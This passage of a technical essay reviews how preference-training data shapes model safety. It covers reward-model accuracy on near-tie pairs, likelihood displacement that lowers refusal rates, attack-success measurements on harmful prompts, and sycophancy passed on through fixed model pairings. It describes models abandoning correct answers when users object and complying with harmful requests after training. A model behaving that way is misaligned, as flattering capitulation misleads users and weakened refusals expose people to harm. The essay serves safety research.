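A single comparison can turn up thousands of exclusive features, few of which matter for safety. The researchers had not yet tried the tool on leading models. They suggest it might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, which is possible, but OpenAI released that update despite a warning from its expert testers.

Finding flaws that all versions share requires a different kind of search. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that repeatedly rewrites prompts to find ones that trigger a given kind of failure in a single model. They used it on leading models and on Tulu 3, whose training data is public. Among Tulu 3's roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples, about 250 correct a false claim about an invention, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true claims in the same format. For example, it was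 asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod and replied that he didn't.

Many flaws that Tulu 3 picked up in supervised fine-tuning survived both DPO and reinforcement learning, although these stages could make them stronger or weaker. Sampling from several of its later checkpoints would therefore often have produced versions of the same mistake. Murray and colleagues reduced one of these flaws, false rejections, by removing some of the misleading examples or adding questions about real inventors.

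## What judges and training do with similar and dissimilar answers

Sampling a misbehavior among the candidate answers does little to correct it unless the judge notices which answer is better and training turns that choice into better behavior. This may not work well when two answers are too similar or differ in ways unrelated to safety.

### Judging near-ties

Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* picked the better of two answers and rated how much better it was. Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, then measured how often each agreed with the annotators.

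| Annotators' rating of the chosen answer | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

On the most similar pairs of answers, both models did barely better than chance. This may be due to the annotators as much as the models, since annotators also agreed with each other less often on similar answers.

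The safety labels show the same pattern. When exactly one answer was unsafe, the safety model picked the safe one 94.3% of the time. It agreed with the annotators on only 56.9% of pairs with two safe answers and 59.9% of pairs with two unsafe ones. Those pairs made up 82% of the safety data, which is why the model's overall accuracy was only 64.5%.

Near-ties also became much more common over Meta's 14 weekly batches of comparisons, while strong preferences became rarer. Meta attributes this to its improving models, which often gave two equally good answers. Sampling from two model variants at different temperatures did not prevent the trend, although near-ties might have increased faster without this sampling.

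Meta tried requiring a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the annotator's preference was stronger. This raised the helpfulness model's accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but left it at about 54% on the closest ones.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured how much weak preferences matter for training. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons, changing only the order of the data. They defined a pair's preference strength as the gap between the scores of its chosen and rejected answers, averaged across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which means the models tended to score the answer the annotator had rejected higher.

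GPT-4 then relabeled a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those with a strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. In one high-strength example, the user asks for a singer's home address, and one answer refuses while the other supplies an address.

The researchers also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The weakest fifth of the pairs made the models worse, and the next fifth left them at about 50% accuracy. The remaining pairs helped, but the strongest tenth was not the best training set on its own. The researchers suspect that very strong pairs contain simple patterns that a model can learn instead of the intended preference. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, also got better reward models by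 filtering for large, consistent differences, and found that the same filtering improved DPO.

Such filters could remove the comparisons that matter most for a rare flaw. The ten reward models were siblings trained on the same labels, so they may share mistakes. Suppose most annotators overlook the misread weight in the French dosage prompt, but one marks the overdose as worse. All ten models might score the overdose higher, and the correct label would then look like an error. Wang and colleagues also propose flipping labels that look wrong, which in this case would train the model to prefer the overdose.

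### How two refusals can teach a model to comply

Near-ties can do more damage in DPO. Training can widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers while making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than either. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

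When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" became more likely.

The reason lies in how a model scores words. It represents each word z as a list of numbers, w_z, and gives a high score to words whose lists match its internal state. If we consider only how training changes that state, the score of each word moves in proportion to

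$$w_z \cdot (w_{\text{chosen}} - w_{\text{rejected}})$$

Subtracting the lists for two similar words removes much of what they have in common, and the remainder may match a word with the opposite meaning. In a made-up example, the first number for each word shows how affirmative it is, and the second how plain it is. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1), so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises the score of "Yes" by 2, leaves "No" unchanged and lowers "Never" by 2. If the probabilities start at 85% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes", they end at about 69%, 1% and 30%. The model now favors "No" over "Never" more strongly, but it is also six times as likely to answer "Yes".

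Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models safer. They sampled two answers from each model to each unsafe prompt and marked refusals as preferred over other answers, using a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused so often that both answers were refusals on more than 70% of prompts. After DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

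These models had plenty of matching pairs partly because their refusals clustered on certain prompts. If every prompt had the same refusal rate, about 65% of Gemma's pairs and 55% of Llama's would have contained two refusals.

The researchers predicted which pairs would cause displacement with a measure of similarity they call the CHES score. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal states over the words of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

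$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

Pairs with higher CHES scores caused more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so a filter based only on wording could miss the harmful pairs. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores made the models refuse more often than before. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one non-refusal. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered refusal rates, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

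The late snapshots of a safety-trained model would probably also refuse most unsafe prompts. Pairing their answers could therefore cause the same problem as sampling twice from one model, while a sibling that sometimes complies would provide better pairs. In the same study, human-labeled pairs from a varied set of models caused no displacement. The experiments used small models and DPO or a similar method, so they don't show whether RLHF with a separate reward model has this problem.

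Similar answers do not always harm training. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs of math solutions from a smaller model. The trained model scored 57.26% when the chosen solution was right and the rejected one wrong, 57.09% when both were wrong, and 56.63% when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. The models evidently learned little from whether the final answer was correct, so this is weak evidence that two unsafe answers can teach a model to be safe.

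### Answers from other models

Candidates from other models can make pairs less similar, but Wang and colleagues found in *More is Less* that these candidates made six models less safe. They compared seven ways of building pairs, and the table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The keyword measure is cruder and counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

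| Source of the pairs | Attack success, GPT-4o judge | Attack success, keywords |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 16% | 43% |
| Six models of similar size, ranked by a reward model | 26% | 47% |
| Original pairs labeled by people | 27% | 58% |
| All 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 30% | 43% |
| A larger model's answer chosen, the model's own rejected | 50% | 76% |
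| GPT-4o's answer chosen, the model's own rejected | 56% | 74% |
| Human-preferred answer chosen, the model's own rejected | 64% | 87% |

On tests of general ability, where the pairs came from ordinary prompts, the seven methods gave nearly equal results.

To explain the gap in safety, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer, the classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly. The DPO training loss also fell close to zero within a few steps, which suggests the model had found a shortcut. The model's own answers were harder to separate, and the loss fell slowly.

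Across the trained models, attacks succeeded least often when the chosen and rejected answers were moderately separable, which Wang and colleagues call a "sweet spot". If the answers are too easy to separate, a model can learn superficial cues, and if they are too hard to separate, the pairs may contain little information about safety.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't find the cue. In one test, attacks succeeded 51% of the time after training on human-preferred answers paired with the model's own. The rate was 49% when the researchers matched the average length of the answers, 60% when they removed odd formatting, and 53% when they matched the answers' relevance to the prompt. The most separable datasets were also the ones in which the source alone decided the label, so the experiment can't fully distinguish the two effects.

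The comparison between the model's own answers and the pool of 11 is cleaner, because a reward model ranked the answers in both cases. Across all six models, attacks succeeded 86 times in 600 after training on a model's own answers and 133 times in 600 after training on the pool. But the keyword measure reverses the order, with 325 successes for the models' own answers and 218 for the pool, which did better in five of the six models and tied in the sixth.

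After training on its own answers, Mistral-7B-v0.3 gave 68 answers without a standard refusal phrase, but the judge found only three of them fully harmful. After training on the pool, it gave 12 such answers, and the judge counted five successful attacks. The average harm scores were almost identical, at 1.30 and 1.32, so the pool mainly changed how this model refused. The evidence against fixed pairings with a stronger model is much firmer. According to the GPT-4o judge, training on those pairings did worse than training on the model's own answers for all six models. It also did worse on the keyword measure, with one exception. Attacks on Llama 2 7B succeeded 64% of the time after training with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses, and 66% after training on its own.

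The study also provides little evidence about rare misbehavior. Its test prompts are plain harmful requests, such as one for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, and the trained models often complied.

### Whether sibling answers count as on-policy

A sibling checkpoint's answers fall somewhere between a model's own answers and those of an unrelated model. Pan and colleagues count a recent checkpoint's answers as on-policy. They note that sampling throughout training is expensive because it requires repeated access to a judge. A cheaper method is to generate one batch of answers before training starts or resumes and mix it with existing data from other models.

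How recent a checkpoint has to be is still unclear and may depend on the stage of training. Sun and colleagues found that outside answers helped a model more early in preference training, while its own answers helped more later. A distant sibling might therefore be more useful at the start than near the end.

In one part of training *Llama 2*, Meta sampled several answers, kept the one with the highest reward and trained the model to imitate it. At first, each version learned only from answers by the version before it, and the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Meta then included the best answers from all earlier versions, which it says fixed such problems, though it gives no figures. An older checkpoint might likewise supply a safe response that the policy has forgotten. But Meta used the older answers only as good examples, whereas a preference pair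 can also use one as the bad example.

### How the source of an answer becomes a shortcut

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how easily a model can use style to predict which answer won. Suppose one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. If they use some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, at rates p_c and p_r, then a rule based only on that feature predicts the winner with accuracy

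$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If the first model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the rule is right 75% of the time. For two siblings with rates of 52% and 48%, it is right only 52% of the time.

A judge weakens the shortcut further by sometimes preferring the second model. If the first model wins a fraction w of the comparisons and bullet points don't affect the judge, the gap in the formula shrinks to |2w − 1| times its original size. In the first example, with a win rate of 60%, bullet points predict the winner only 55% of the time. This gives a developer who mixes siblings a good reason to judge each pair instead of always marking the newest checkpoint as the winner.

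The average can hide larger differences on particular kinds of prompts. For example, one model might use more bullet points than the other on coding questions but fewer on medical questions. These differences would cancel out in the average, but the policy could still learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

Real pairs were easy to tell apart. Curci and colleagues used 11 formatting features, such as bold text, to classify solutions to grade-school math problems as chosen or rejected. Their classifier ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another. In data from a pool with a judge, the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs. When Qwen3-4B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, the chosen answer was longer in 82%.

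The researchers then trained six models on each kind of data. The judged pool improved all six on average, while the fixed pair made half of them worse and helped the rest much less or not at all. Another method drew answers from nine models and used benchmark scores instead of a judge to decide which model should win. It did better than the average fixed pair for three of four trained models, but much worse than the judged pool. The tests covered truthfulness, math, coding and following instructions, but not harmful requests.

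This study and *More is Less* both found that fixed pairings did badly and that results were better when the winner could come from any model in a pool. They seem to conflict over whether a pool is better than a model's own answers, but Curci and colleagues did not test that.

Unwanted differences between paired answers carry over into the trained model. *DCRM* compares how the answers in training pairs differ with how a model's answers change after training, and finds similar patterns for both relevant and irrelevant features. Choosing pairs from more combinations increased the share of useful differences in most settings.

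Even when all the answers come from one model, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers may not work best. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes scoring many answers to each prompt and building pairs from seven points in the range of scores. A rejected answer about two standard deviations below the average worked better than the very worst one. But when a safety flaw is rare, a single unsafe answer among many good ones may well have the lowest score, and a developer following this rule would leave it out.

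### Weak answers paired with weaker ones

Curci and colleagues were testing the claim in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than its own. In that paper's main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average score on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original *Tulu 3* preference data, which was made with much stronger models and a GPT-4o judge, gave a score of 63.0.

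The researchers tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the models' answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between the paired models grew to about 0.55 points, after which the gains leveled off. Two late snapshots of one training run may differ by much less than that.

Pairing answers from a large model with those from a slightly smaller one could even do harm. A model trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model ended up worse than before. As in Razin and colleagues' experiments, both answers became less likely during training. The researchers suspect this hurts most when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behavior.

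In the case closest to mixing old and new checkpoints, Llama 3.1 8B was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model from the same family. This raised its average score by 0.4 points, while training with the labels reversed lowered it by 0.7. A weaker version can therefore provide useful rejected answers even when no answer in the data is better than what the model already writes.

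A proof for a simple kind of classifier helps explain this. Training moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one, so it follows the difference between them. A mistake that both teachers make in the same way largely cancels out, so the student doesn't learn it from them but doesn't learn to avoid it either.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that data from a single pair of models matched judged data, while Curci and colleagues found that it did clearly worse. The two studies used different prompts, source models and trained models, and nobody has yet established which difference matters. Even so, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes turning to the method when imitating the better answers no longer helped. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same kind of data to train a model that sends each word to a few specialized subnetworks. The model's accuracy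 fell until its developers turned off two mechanisms that spread work among the subnetworks, but a conventional model did not have this problem.

### Sycophancy from ordinary-looking pairs

Fixed pairings can also pass on misbehavior that no judge could see in the pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer a factual question correctly and then switch to a wrong answer when the user objects. They tested 1,000 questions with 11 objections. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterward.

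About half of the DPO data paired chosen answers from Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Most of the remaining data came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Training on that data alone produced less than half of the increase.

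The pairs looked harmless. Only 11 conversations in the dataset had a user correct a fact, and the model never gave in. When exactly one of two answers accepted a user's false claim, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues used a method designed to find the examples responsible for a behavior, but removing 60,000 of them didn't reduce the sycophancy. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the dataset.

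The researchers then trained models on 15 pairings of teacher models. If the models behind the chosen and rejected answers give in at rates s_C and s_R, the quantity

$$\ln\left(\frac{s_C}{s_R}\right)$$

explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Six other preference-training methods produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Imitating only the chosen answers produced much less.

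This matters for sibling checkpoints because a newer one is usually better overall but may be worse in one respect. If a developer always marks the newer checkpoint's answer as the winner, training might strengthen a new flaw even when no sampled answer shows it. As with amplification, the ratio between the two checkpoints' rates of misbehavior can be large even when both rates are tiny. We don't know whether rare misbehavior spreads this way, because Blank and colleagues studied one fairly common behavior in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

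They recommend choosing source models with similar levels of sycophancy, and suggest judging answers from a large pool as a practical way to do so. With siblings, a developer could measure how often each checkpoint shows the known kinds of misbehavior before deciding how to pair them.

### Rating each answer separately

Comparisons can't show that two unsafe answers are both unacceptable, but a separate safety label for each answer can. Meta used such labels to train the safety reward model for *Llama 2*, adding a second term to the usual training loss. A typical loss of this kind is

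$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r) - \lambda \sum_{i \in \{c,r\}} \big[s_i \log \sigma(r_i) + (1-s_i)\log(1-\sigma(r_i))\big]$$

Here r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, s_i is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and λ sets the weight of the labels. The function σ converts a score to a probability, and a score of zero gives 50%.

Suppose two answers that recommend an ibuprofen overdose score 3 and 2, and the judge slightly prefers the first. These scores satisfy the comparison term fairly well, although both are high. The label term pushes both scores below zero, so a policy that later writes either answer gets a low reward.

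Meta's extra term raised the share of unsafe answers that scored below zero from 73.0% to 90.4%. The model's accuracy in predicting which of two unsafe answers annotators preferred hardly changed, from 59.5% to 59.9%. Meta doesn't report how many safe answers also fell below zero, so part of the improvement may come from the model scoring all answers lower.

Labeling depends on the judge recognizing the misbehavior, and a judge that shares the policy's mistaken belief will label the overdose safe. The labels must also describe the answer itself. KTO, which trains on good and bad examples without pairing them, was one of the six methods with which Blank and colleagues found as much sycophancy as with DPO, but the labels in that experiment still came from the original chosen and rejected answers.

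### Keeping unanimous sets for review

A pipeline that keeps only pairs with a clear winner discards the sets in which every answer fails. Those sets are the best evidence a developer has of a flaw that is rare across prompts. If the policy misreads a child's weight and recommends an overdose 95% of the time on some prompt, there is an 81% chance that all four samples will contain the overdose. The chance falls to 6% if the policy makes the error half the time, and to practically zero if it makes it once in 500 answers. Four unsafe answers out of four therefore suggest that drawing more samples from the same checkpoint won't help much in finding a safe one.

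The developer could then look for a sound answer from a sibling or an independently trained model, ask the policy for several different answers, or have an expert write one. Pairing the expert's answer with the policy's failure would repeat the kind of fixed pairing that did badly in *More is Less*. Having the policy write a corrected reply in its own style, with the expert's answer as a guide, might avoid this problem. None of these studies tested that approach.

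Razin and colleagues' results suggest leaving pairs of refusals out of DPO, but a person should still read some of the sets in which every answer looks safe, in case the judge has missed an error that all the answers share. If one set in 500 contains such an error, a reviewer picking sets at random has to read about 1,500 for a 95% chance of finding one. Checking prompts with unusual units, languages or formats first would probably take much less reading.
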